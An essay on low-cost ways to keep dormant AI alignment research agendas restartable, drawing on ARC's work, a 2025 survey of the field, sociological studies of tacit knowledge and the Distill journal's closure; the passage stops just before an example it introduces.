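# Low-cost ways to keep an alignment research agenda revivable

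## What an agenda consists of and what it means to keep one revivable

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, and keep doing so as the systems grow more capable. Researchers disagree about how to solve it and pursue many lines of work, called research agendas. Arb Research's yearly survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), is organised by agenda. *Methodology*, which explains how the survey was made, describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans several papers and organisations. It may be held together by similar methods, similar aims, "or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas, such as the AI company Anthropic's work on circuits inside neural networks, have a clear centre. Others, such as the everyday training of existing models to behave better, have hundreds of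 contributors and no leader.

An alignment research agenda can stop when a grant runs out, a lead researcher takes another job, or an organisation changes its strategy. Whoever cares about the work can then let it lapse or pay a small sum to keep it restartable. How to spend that money depends on what the agenda consists of, which can be divided into five parts: results, tools and data, open problems, research judgement, and people and their contacts.

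### The five parts in one agenda

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small theoretical group in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. Arb Research lists its agenda as "heuristic explanations". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) writes that ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of why a trained neural network behaves as it does on its training data, use them to predict how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs, and turn those predictions into a better training objective. At present nobody can do the first step for a large model. Christiano notes, for example, that people can measure how many random mathematics problems GPT-5.6 solves by testing it, but can't predict that rate by analysing the arithmetic inside the model.

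ARC currently aims to estimate facts about a network's outputs from its internal workings at least as accurately as sampling does, where sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling is hard to beat for common behaviour but works poorly for rare behaviour. The typical error of an average over n runs is proportional to 1/√n, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. A behaviour that occurs on one input in a billion has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million runs. A catastrophic action by an otherwise reliable model could be that rare, so a method that estimates its probability from the model's internal workings would be valuable.

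The results of this agenda are theorems, conjectures and estimation methods. ARC reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems that can be written as expectations of random products. If the written record of these results were lost, newcomers would have to derive them again, which would be slow, though they would know that somebody had once succeeded.

Tools and data let a researcher check a new idea against the old ones. ARC has estimation algorithms for random MLPs (simple layered networks with random weights) and launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on them. Without working code and a fixed scoring method, a newcomer could read about an estimator and still be unable to tell whether a new one beats it.

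The open problems connect that contest to alignment. Christiano lists what ARC still has to achieve: finding explanations automatically and efficiently for trained networks, extending the methods to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions that sampling cannot answer. Someone who inherited the results and the code without this list might spend years improving estimates for random networks, which is respectable mathematics but was only meant as a step toward these goals.

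Research judgement is the sense of which problem to attack next, which objections matter, and when to give up on an approach. Some of it is published. Christiano mentions in a footnote that ARC has done little recent work on the last step of its plan because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. That remark could save a new team months. Much of the rest is published late or never. One hard question in the discussion of David Matolcsi's 2025 critique, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is how a method could reliably explain scheming (a model behaving well in training for the sake of some other goal) without spending effort on every other feature that is irrelevant to the model's performance. Someone newly back at ARC later commented that the group had much clearer answers to most of the questions in 2026 than in 2025, so for some period readers of that page had the objections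 without ARC's replies.

People hold this judgement, and their contacts determine who else can acquire it. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit by an outsider who had been curious about ARC's work since its founding and was invited by Mike Winer, a physics postdoc who has co-written work with ARC. A group also finds reviewers, recruits and funders through its contacts, and sometimes gets access to models and computing power. When the group breaks up, its papers remain online, but invitations like Winer's stop.

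### Active, dormant, revivable, dead

An agenda is active while someone is producing new results on it and dormant once no one is. A dormant agenda is revivable if a specified team could restart it from what its people kept, within a specified time and budget. It is dead if no team anyone could plausibly assemble could restart it without redoing the original research.

Calling an agenda "revivable" means little without naming the team and the limits, because the same papers and code might be enough for two mathematicians with a year but useless to one engineer with a month. Even an agenda that produces papers every month can end when one person resigns, if most of what makes it work is in that person's head.

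It is easy to claim that someone could restart an agenda, so the term "revivable" needs a test. As a working definition, a revival test is a trial in which newcomers, using only what the original team kept, must reproduce a core result, explain why a known dead end failed, and extend the work to a new case within a fixed time and budget. If the upkeep plan pays a caretaker to answer questions, the newcomers may question the caretaker, but they may not contact the founder.

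Each task tests for a different kind of loss. Reproducing a result exposes missing code, missing data and unstated steps. But newcomers can sometimes do this by following a recipe, so the trial needs the other two tasks. Explaining a dead end takes judgement, since published papers mostly record what worked. Extending the work shows whether the newcomers can do research or only repeat it. For ARC's agenda, one might give two recent mathematics PhDs three months to rebuild an estimator that matches sampling on random networks, explain why ARC dropped an earlier approach, and then handle a type of network the existing methods do not cover. The best length and team are debatable, but both should be fixed before the trial, and the original team should write down the answer to the second task before it leaves.

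### How a complete archive can fail

Suppose ARC had closed on the day before that 2026 comment under Matolcsi's critique, and a library had saved every paper, blog post and program the group ever released. The newcomers would probably pass the first task, since the methods are public, but they would struggle with the second. They would find a detailed list of obstacles and, elsewhere, ARC's later posts on how its thinking had changed, and they would have to work out for themselves which obstacles the newer ideas removed. They might reasonably conclude that the obstacles had made the agenda unworkable. They might also spend their three months reconstructing answers that a former member could have given in a short conversation. The archive would be complete, but it would still be an inert record, material that survives but that no one available can use to continue the work.

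Archives can also contain errors that only an insider would notice. Soon after Arb Research's survey came out, a commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment agenda, pointed out that the company's entry listed three outputs under invented titles and a critique that did not exist. The links were right, but the titles were plausible composites of the company's themes, apparently from a language model. One comment was enough to get the titles corrected because AE Studio was still active and somebody there read the page. For a dormant agenda, the false titles could have stood for years.

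### How small many living agendas are

Many alignment agendas are small enough that losing one or two people could endanger them. Arb Research estimates the staff of most agendas it lists in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time or the same amount shared among several people.

| Agenda | Aim | Estimated FTEs | Outputs listed, year to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
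| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents, covering humans and AIs, that defines when two are aligned | 3 | 6 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Find the brain circuits behind social and moral instincts and adapt them for AI | 1–5 | 6 |
| Heuristic explanations | ARC's agenda, as above | 1–10 | 5 |
| Sparse coding | Break a network's internal activity into separately interpretable features | 50–100 | 44 |

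On these figures, sparse coding has roughly 17 to 33 times as many staff as the learning-theoretic agenda. The entry for brain-like AGI safety names only one researcher, Steve Byrnes. These three agendas are not unusual among theoretical ones. *Theory*, the survey's page for that branch, has nine agendas with four to ten papers each.

The compilers acknowledge that the estimates are rough. They describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the field, spent about two hours on each entry, and used only public information, though they asked ten friends to review the draft and then fifty technical researchers to check the parts nearest their expertise. Their account of their methods doesn't explain how they estimated the headcounts, and a range of 1 to 10 suggests they had little idea of the actual number. The same person can also appear under several agendas, so adding up the figures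 would count some people twice. The estimates are good enough to show that sparse coding is many times larger than the learning-theoretic agenda, but too rough to show whether brain-like AGI safety is smaller than heuristic explanations. The figure for ARC may also be out of date, since Christiano said in August 2026 that the group would probably grow rapidly within months.

The survey covers roughly 70 agendas and ends with a "graveyard" of two that its compilers know to be inactive. One is half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, including its work on JEPA (an architecture that learns by predicting abstract representations of its input). The other is "science of evals", the study of how to make tests of AI models trustworthy. Beside the graveyard, the survey briefly lists organisations that published no technical safety work during the year but are otherwise active. For most of these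 entries, the compilers asked the people involved whether they had missed anything.

Two dead agendas in seventy is probably an undercount. The compilers split and merge agendas every year, so a line of work can be absorbed into another without anyone recording its end. Conversely, agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, remains on the live list with ten outputs, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed its team for it. The two entries in the graveyard don't explain why the work stopped or what a restart would need. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. After the last edition, one of the compilers said they were thinking of replacing the annual survey with a continuously updated one, which would at least show sooner when an agenda becomes inactive.

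### The 2026 dispute over who works on methods meant to last

How much the small size of these agendas matters depends partly on whether larger groups are doing the same work. People argued about this in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears. The argument began on 12 June, when Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett wrote in *PSA* (2026) that almost nobody is working directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. They listed ARC, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered individuals at universities or working independently. They said most of the safety community does less direct work, such as policy or testing models for dangerous capabilities. They took no view on whether this was a mistake, and later softened the title because they came to think it was needlessly provocative.

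Christiano appears to have written the fullest reply, because another commenter credits him with its argument and he quotes his own 2016 essay elsewhere in the thread. He put the number of people doing direct alignment work at "probably a few hundred", counting those who study how current models generalise, how to supervise them and how to read their internals. He thinks that excluding such work because it may not scale indefinitely stretches the definition. He also granted much of the underlying point, saying that far more investment has gone into incremental improvements than into indefinitely scalable methods, which he thinks machine learning researchers and policy makers predictably underrate.

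The two sides disagree about whether lessons from today's models will apply to superintelligent ones. As one commenter reconstructed the post's argument, while unsure how far to accept it, what works on current systems reveals little about superintelligent ones, and people who try to align current systems drift towards methods that work only because the models are weak. Another asked why ARC's speculative form of interpretability should count as alignment when research building on existing interpretability did not. A third pointed out that a method might need to work only for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors. That would be much easier than finding a method that works at any level of capability.

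Much of this disagreement is about the word "alignment". There was little dispute that few people work on indefinitely scalable methods, and nobody in the thread pointed to a large group who do. Several of the corrections came from small groups the post had missed. One, from the group behind the learning-theoretic agenda, read in full, "We at CORAL also work on alignment". Two people who know the field well had overlooked an active agenda with about three researchers, and they could as easily have failed to notice if work on it had stopped.

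On 4 August, Christiano announced that he was again leading ARC. He guessed that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In that case, he argued, other safety work would buy time to develop a different approach, probably "months or years rather than decades", amid a good deal of chaos, so it makes sense to do some of the thinking now. A commenter objected that no current technique has a realistic chance of scaling further, and that most so-called alignment research is just building training environments loosely associated with good behaviour. Christiano has more faith in current methods. He named their unused potential as one of the main arguments against a project like ARC, because developers could push them much harder and an AI takeover might result from doing this poorly.

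His percentages are one informed person's guesses, and he has an obvious stake in ARC. The point about timing depends less on them. The people most likely to want a dormant agenda back are those whose preferred methods have just failed, and they would be in a hurry. A five-year revival would be of little use to them, so a revival test should probably have a time limit of months.

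## Written records compared with teaching by people

If newcomers have only months to restart an agenda, it matters how they learn what the original team knew. They can read the team's records or learn from someone who did the work. Files cost almost nothing to store, but teaching requires a person who has stayed familiar with the work. Sociologists and economists have disagreed for decades about how much reading can replace teaching.

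Codified knowledge has been written down, so others can store and copy it without the author. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that people have not fully written down. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions. There is disagreement about whether tacit knowledge could ever be fully written down.

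### The case that some know-how needs a teacher

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis explains that Polanyi also had a political purpose. He feared that governments would try to plan science, and in 1940 he helped to form a society to defend its freedom. Tacit knowledge supported his case, because a ministry can't run research if only practising researchers have the knowledge that research depends on. His political purpose is a reason to want evidence beyond his own examples, though it doesn't make him wrong.

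Some of the best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Success was easy to judge, because the laser either worked or didn't. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied the know-how.

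Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned, or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how that he mapped involved somebody moving for a longer period. Having the information was also not enough to teach it. Collins twice heard of people who had tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

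Even the experts often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A team that tried to follow the equations found the machining impossible. But another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly by hand, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded. Collins thought that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this component.

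The study has a serious weakness as proof that the know-how could not be written down, because the laboratories were competing and some of them held information back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that people publish enough to show they have done something but never enough for others to do it too. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The failures therefore partly reflect how little the scientists chose to write. Collins mentions a later, much fuller article, with scale drawings, machining instructions and part numbers, which would have been a fairer test. An American university laboratory was trying to follow it when he wrote. The laboratory began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

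Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a later case in which the experts did try to teach. A Moscow group had reported for about twenty years that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extremely slowly. Western physicists wanted such a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but they couldn't reproduce the measurement. In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow and a Moscow researcher then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still couldn't reproduce it. The researcher returned to Glasgow in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work they measured a value as high as Moscow's. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

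Much of what the visitor taught the Glasgow physicists was patience. They would have accepted a disappointing value after a morning of similar readings, whereas he would go on adjusting the apparatus slightly for days. He also showed them how to get through trial runs faster and how much grease to put on the thread that held the crystal. A 1985 book by the Moscow group had already mentioned the grease, and even suggested pork fat. It also showed the very short thread the group used, but a reader could easily have taken the drawing for a rough diagram. A few days in Moscow also led the Glasgow group to trust the Russian results, and that trust kept them going through months of failure. Newcomers to a dormant agenda who cannot reproduce one of its results will also have to decide whether to keep trying, and they will probably give up sooner without some reason to trust the original team.

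Collins sorts what people learn on such visits into five kinds:

- know-how that the experts conceal, or that journals have no room for
- details that never come up because expert and learner are paying attention to different variables
- things a person can show but not describe, such as the right amount of grease
- habits that matter although nobody has noticed that they do
- abilities, like speaking grammatically, that people exercise without knowing how

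The last kind is the most likely to be impossible to write down, but Collins found none of it in the sapphire case, because both groups already shared broad scientific training. An Australian group reported an independent replication in July 1999, so a visit from the experts was probably not the only way to get the result.

### What happens to a skill that nobody practises

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether a whole field could lose its know-how. Their 1995 study of nuclear weapons design, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers had decades of records and very large computer models, but they still relied on experience to judge which results to trust. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but could not, because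 the subject was "too dynamic". Interviewees said that a new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, there were about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Junior designers took their results to senior ones for review, so the group partly shared the judgement.

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi argue that a field can lose knowledge even if every document survives. Skills decay without practice, and if the people who have them leave no successors, later generations must create the skills again, which may take as long as it did the first time. They point out that Soviet designers had a detailed description of an American weapon and still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original American project. Britain also took longer, although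 several British scientists had worked on that project.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. The Soviet Union had to build a new industry in a country devastated by war, so much of the four years it took had causes other than gaps in a description. Dennis cites a second American weapons laboratory that had full access to the first one's documents and still failed in its first two tests, but MacKenzie notes that this laboratory deliberately chose not to copy the earlier designs. Many of the interviewees also opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to say that their skill depends on constant practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem, which is partly why they also looked at the copying attempts.

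They also concede that a revival could go faster than the original work. People who know that a task is possible search with more confidence, can bring skills from neighbouring fields, and may find a simpler route. A team reviving an alignment agenda could hire people with most of the general skills, because the field of machine learning is large and active. But nobody has yet shown that ARC's main goal, for example, is achievable, so a team reviving its agenda could not draw confidence from an earlier success.

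Dennis describes missing tacit knowledge as a "show slower", which causes more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait but doesn't make success impossible. Ritchie's later *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) also gives tacit knowledge a more modest role, counting its erosion as one of several things that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with the unravelling of institutions and supplies. But if people need a dormant agenda back within months, a long delay is as bad as failure. Some defence programmes pay to keep design teams in practice partly for this reason.

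Countries that set out to acquire such skills mostly trained their own people. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful national programmes almost never recruited experienced foreigners for significant work. They sent some of their own scientists to foreign laboratories early on, then brought them home to build up the programme. This suggests that a laboratory can spread its agenda by hosting outsiders for a time, without giving up any of its own staff. This method works only while some laboratory is still doing the research.

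### The case that people could write much more down

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that much of what scholars call tacit knowledge could be written down, but no one has spent the resources to do it. Writing takes an expert's time, and its value depends on how many people will read the result and how long it will stay correct. Four colleagues who talk every day have little reason to write down what all of them know. An outsider who found no documents might conclude that their knowledge couldn't be put into words, when they had never needed to write it down.

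If Cowan and colleagues are right, a threatened agenda should be easier to save than MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument implies. A month of writing that was not worth the trouble while the group was together may be worth paying for just before it breaks up. But by then the researchers are looking for other jobs, and the future team that would benefit is not there to pay them, so someone else has to.

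People have sometimes turned tacit knowledge into equipment and training. Dennis describes the early days of PCR, a method for copying DNA, when each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. That was worth developing because a great many laboratories wanted PCR, whereas an agenda with three researchers has no such market.

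Other kinds of codification take very little effort. Collins suggests that scientists should report how hard a result was to get. In his made-up example, a group states that its first success took 17 months and about 165 attempts, and that a new sample now takes around seven attempts. A reader would know from this that a dozen failures are no reason to doubt the result. Alignment researchers could similarly report how many training runs it took for an effect to appear, or how many weeks someone spent on a lemma before finding the right statement of it.

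Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, reply that any discussion of codification has to separate knowledge about the world from skill. Someone can learn every fact about how an expert works and still be unable to do the work. Johnson and colleagues add that knowledge usually loses something when people codify it, and that most useful knowledge mixes the written and the unwritten. They also deny that codification is always progress, and they see limited practical use in stretching the definition of what people could write down.

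Christiano's footnote on why ARC set aside the last step of its plan can save a newcomer time, but it doesn't pass on his ability to recognise the next bottleneck. A written account also records only what people thought when they wrote it. If ARC had thoroughly documented its replies to critics in 2025, the record would have contained answers that the group had improved on a year later.

Both sides can accept that most groups leave a good deal unwritten, but they disagree about whether paying for more writing would fix this. The TEA laser study can't settle the question, because the scientists who published on the laser were withholding information. The sapphire case is more helpful. After the Glasgow physicists had watched the visitor at work, they and Collins could put a good part of what they had learned into words. Before that, neither group knew which parts needed saying. An expert who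 tries to write a complete guide alone will therefore probably leave out things a beginner needs. It would be better to have a newcomer attempt the work while the expert is still available, and to write down the answer each time the newcomer gets stuck.

### The argument against relying on documents, premise by premise

The claim that documents alone cannot preserve an agenda rests on three premises:

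1. Continuing an agenda takes know-how as well as facts.
2. The documents leave out some of that know-how.
3. Newcomers cannot recover the missing part within the time and budget available.

Research almost certainly takes know-how, although most of the evidence comes from laboratory work. Collins admits that he chose a field unusually good for illustrating his thesis. He believes the argument applies to theory too, but notes that theorists in earlier studies were not conscious of learning much outside formal channels. A mathematical agenda such as ARC's has no manual techniques like greasing a thread, and a complete proof contains nearly everything a trained reader needs to check it. The tacit knowledge is probably mostly in how to choose problems and approaches, which people need much more for producing new results than for verifying old ones.

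The second premise is true of nearly every real archive, but it describes the documents people happened to write, and a group could write better ones. The premise therefore supports a warning about existing archives more than a conclusion about what documents can do.

The most doubtful premise is that newcomers cannot fill the gaps themselves. People rediscover things, borrow from neighbouring fields and find new methods, as the Australian group apparently did with sapphire. AI systems that read the records might also fill some gaps. Without a deadline, the premise is almost certainly false, because a capable enough team could eventually redo the original research. It becomes plausible if the team has only months. A misunderstanding about one component delayed a laser laboratory by about half a year, and the Glasgow group needed about a year from its first visit to Moscow, even with an expert's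 help.

### A trial with newcomers and a library

The Nth Country Experiment is the closest thing to a direct test. Pentagon officials started it in 1964 at a laboratory in Livermore, California, to find out whether a few capable physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the laboratory picked three postdoctoral physicists because they didn't know the subject. They worked part-time for three years and submitted a design in 1967. A Livermore weapons designer eventually told them it would have worked.

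This counts against any strong claim that newcomers can't get far without a teacher. The three had general training in physics and access to a library, but nobody to tell them how experienced designers thought, and they still met a standard that experts had set.

However, the physicists in the trial had more help than an archive alone could give. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary passed the description to experienced designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. The physicists therefore had expert feedback on their own ideas for three years. For a dormant alignment agenda, working code with a fixed scoring method might serve a similar purpose, as might a caretaker with a standing duty to keep the materials working and answer questions.

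They also had a fixed goal that other people had already reached, which one of them later called their big advantage over the original scientists. In a revival test, reaching such a goal would be closest to reproducing a core result, and would not show that they could explain a dead end or extend the work to a new case. Because nobody built the design, the trial did not test the practical skills needed to build one. Nautilus concludes that scientific know-how was not the limiting factor for a country that wanted such a weapon, which goes further than a paper design can support. The trial had one team and no comparison group, so nobody can say how much sooner three similar physicists would have finished with a teacher.

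The three people also worked part-time for three years. If each worked half-time, which is only a guess, they put in about four and a half person-years in total. Four full-time newcomers would need more than a year to match that, even if they could divide the work perfectly.

### Measured effects of losing people

In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) estimated how much research suffers when scientists leave, which case studies of how know-how moves between people can't show. He compared two shocks imposed on German science, the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the later Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of the scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of the buildings and other physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect did not last.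 Waldinger also found much larger losses after the dismissal of star scientists.

The obvious implication for a small group is to give people priority over buildings. The study's numbers don't apply directly, because losing even one person from a group of three removes a third of its members, and the effect may not grow in proportion to the share lost. The study also compares people with buildings, not with records. Copies of the dismissed scientists' papers survived elsewhere, so the lasting decline suggests that the papers did not make up for losing the scientists. But part of the decline must reflect that fewer or weaker scientists did less research.

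Buildings are also unusually easy to replace. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, connect Waldinger's result to the fact that basic laboratories and equipment are easy to buy. Nobody sells a replacement for the code and data that an alignment group made for its own use, so losing those could do more lasting damage than losing an office.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The coauthors' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover. The losses depended more on how close a coauthor's topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether the two had worked in the same place, which suggests that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

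The star's papers were all still available, so the collaborators lost something that the papers did not replace. But a fall of 5–8% means they kept most of their productivity, which suggests that a few experienced co-authors could keep an agenda going without its founder. This may be too optimistic for alignment. The collaborators in the study worked in a large, well-funded field and could turn to other topics, and the study counted their papers whether or not they continued the star's line of research. A junior researcher whose only adviser has left would probably lose much more.

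### Measured effects of personal advice

*Workplace Knowledge Flows* (2020), by Jason Sandvik, Richard Saouma, Nathan Seegert and colleagues, describes an experiment in a sales firm that measured what workers gain by talking to each other. The researchers encouraged some workers to seek advice from a randomly chosen partner in structured meetings. Their sales rose by more than 20% on average, and the gains lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Other workers received bonuses tied to a pair's joint results, which raised sales only temporarily.

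Because the researchers assigned the treatments at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the studies of scientists. It suggests a short series of meetings can teach skills that last after the meetings end, provided the learner has a set time to ask questions. A closing research group could easily do the same by having each departing member meet a successor every week, with questions prepared in advance. The group is unlikely to see a gain of the same size, because salespeople make many similar attempts and soon learn whether an idea worked, while a researcher who adopts a colleague's view about which problem to attack may wait a year to find out.

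Martine Haas and Morten Hansen compared documents with advice in *Different Knowledge, Different Benefits* (2007), a study of 182 sales teams in a management consulting company. Teams that used electronic documents from colleagues saved time but did no better work, while those that got personal advice did better work and seemed more competent to clients but saved no time. Teams lost some of these benefits when they had to rework the documents heavily or when an adviser didn't try very hard.

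This suggests paying for both documents and an adviser to support a revival. Good documents should help newcomers reproduce old results quickly, and an adviser should help them make better decisions about what to do with those results. The comparison was observational, though, so teams that sought advice may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their work. The company was also active and full of potential advisers, while a dormant agenda may have only one, whose knowledge becomes more out of date every year. A sales proposal is also a much smaller task than a research project, so the time that documents save may matter less when the hard part is deciding what to try.

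### What each channel carries

No study has compared all the ways of passing on research know-how, so the ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence above. They assume competent newcomers with suitable general training.

| Channel | Facts | Procedures | Reasons for choices | Judgement about what to try next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Well | Partly; authors leave out steps | Poorly; failures rarely appear | Poorly |
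| Working code and detailed instructions | Partly | Well, while the code still runs | Poorly, unless the authors add comments | Poorly, though quick feedback helps newcomers to develop their own |
| Frank notes on failures and difficulty | Well | Partly | Well, for questions the authors foresaw | Partly; the notes go out of date |
| A caretaker who has done the work and answers questions | Well | Well, if the newcomer knows what to ask | Well, while memory lasts | Partly |
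| Months or years of work beside an active researcher | Well, but slowly | Well | Well | Best of the five, though it may take years |

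## Written distillations and machine-checked proofs

A group that is about to lose its funding can still improve its records before it breaks up. It can write a distillation, which re-explains existing research to make it easier to learn. If its results are theorems, it can also produce machine-checked proofs, which are detailed enough for a computer to verify every step.

### What a distillation adds to the papers

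Researchers often publish an idea in the first form that worked, with awkward notation and few examples, so every later reader has to work to understand it. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares this to the technical debt that builds up when programmers write code quickly and leave problems for later. It adds that some people have a much more developed version of an idea than the public one, partly because journals often won't publish the improved version. If those people leave an agenda, anyone who tries to revive it will have only the public version.

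A distiller tries to write down a better version of an idea, which often means changing the idea itself with new definitions, notation or diagrams. Olah and Carter think distillation can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so they advise against handing it to less skilled writers.

In *Call For Distillers*, Wentworth (2022) asked for people to specialise in distilling alignment research and described two possible jobs. An independent distiller reads published work and explains its motivation, its central intuition and some new examples. An adjunct distiller works with a researcher or small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. An independent distiller can start years after an agenda stops, but an adjunct can work only while the researchers are available, so a group with a few months of funding left should probably pay for an adjunct first.

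Good explanations take a long time to write. Wentworth published one of his results about two months after working out the rough mathematics, because it took so much work to explain. Even then, he had no post that explained well why the result was interesting.

Olah and Carter justify distillation by the number of readers it helps. If explaining an idea takes effort a, and each of N readers needs effort b to understand it, the total is a + bN. With a large audience, raising a to lower b is worthwhile. But a dormant agenda may have two future readers, or none. If eight weeks of writing would save each of two newcomers six weeks, and there is a one in five chance that anyone restarts the agenda, the expected saving is only 2.4 weeks. The better argument for distilling a small agenda is that the people reviving it may have a deadline. If they have three months, six weeks is nearly half their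 time.

Quality is a further problem. After Wentworth's post, contests and training programmes led many people to write distillations. A reviewer later wrote beneath the post that some were great but many were disappointing, because most of the writers were still learning. *How to get people to produce more great exposition* argues that almost nobody can reliably write good explanations, so encouragement and money will mostly produce mediocre ones. Wentworth agreed with this criticism, and also thought the few great explainers should be unusually easy for funders to identify, since their work is public and readers can test their understanding by using it.

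### Whether anyone can distil a running argument

Some readers of Wentworth's post doubted that distillation is a separate activity. A theorem is hard to dispute even if it is badly written up, so somebody else can explain it better. Much conceptual work on alignment is more like a long argument across blog posts, papers and talks, in which people start from different assumptions and sometimes retract what they said. It is not obvious what a distiller should write down, and a tidy summary could easily present one side's view as settled.

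However, a distillation can leave the argument unsettled and still explain who holds which position, what they mean by their terms, which objections they have answered and which claims they have dropped. *The benefits of distillation in research* similarly argues that shared definitions and a clear view of the disagreements stop people from talking past each other. A dated list of objections and replies would have helped readers who found Matolcsi's 2025 critique of ARC but not the group's later answers. Such a list goes out of date quickly while the argument continues. It should last longer for a dormant agenda, though results in neighbouring fields can still make it outdated.

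### Why the journal Distill stopped

Olah and Carter published their essay in Distill, an online journal of machine learning research that operated from 2016 to 2021 and offered $10,000 prizes for clear explanation. A little over a year after its formal launch, the journal reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper (Distill, 2018).

In July 2021, Distill's volunteer editors announced a one-year pause, which became indefinite. They explained that several of them had burned out (Distill, 2021). They had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single early article, on top of their regular jobs. They were also mentoring authors whose work they might have to reject, and critics saw the editors' own articles as self-promotion.

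Distill's editors had also lost faith in the idea behind the journal, that publishing there would make institutions treat explanations as real research. Open-minded institutions seemed to take good work seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones did not change their minds. The editors concluded that the main obstacle was that each article took a lot of effort and a rare combination of scientific and design skill. They considered handing the journal to others but preferred to preserve it as it was. Authors can still use its open-source template, but they no longer get the editors' help, which was the largest part of what Distill did.

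This suggests that an alignment group should pay its distillers and accept plainer articles. A successor can manage without interactive diagrams. Fifty hours per article is little more than a week of paid work, but a lot to ask of a volunteer.

### What to write for a successor

An introduction tells readers what a result says. Someone who wants to continue the research also has to decide what to try next, so a distillation written for revival should include:

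- **The reasons for each main choice**, including the alternatives that the group considered.
- **Failed attempts**, with how long each one took and why the group gave up. AI systems benefit from this too. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes a system, built by a team led from Tsinghua University, that translates long proofs into checkable code and records failed paths to avoid repeating them.
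- **The author's current doubts**, with a date.
- **Exercises with answers.** A teacher can notice that a student is confused and step in, but a document can't, so readers need a way to find out for themselves.
- **Conditions for taking the agenda up again**, such as the proof of a missing lemma or the failure of a rival method on a particular test.

The group should leave at least one failed attempt out of the document and keep it in a separate note. Otherwise, newcomers who have to explain a dead end in a revival test can repeat what the document says, and the test won't show whether they understand why the attempt failed.

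The result that Wentworth found hard to explain makes a good short example. It concerns abstractions, meaning summaries that leave out most of a system's detail. An ordinary summary might read:

> An abstraction of a system keeps the information that is relevant far away. Equivalently, it keeps the information that many parts of the system carry redundantly.

This gives a newcomer little to work with. The version below illustrates what a successor could use. It is not Wentworth's own account, and the failed attempt and restart conditions are invented.

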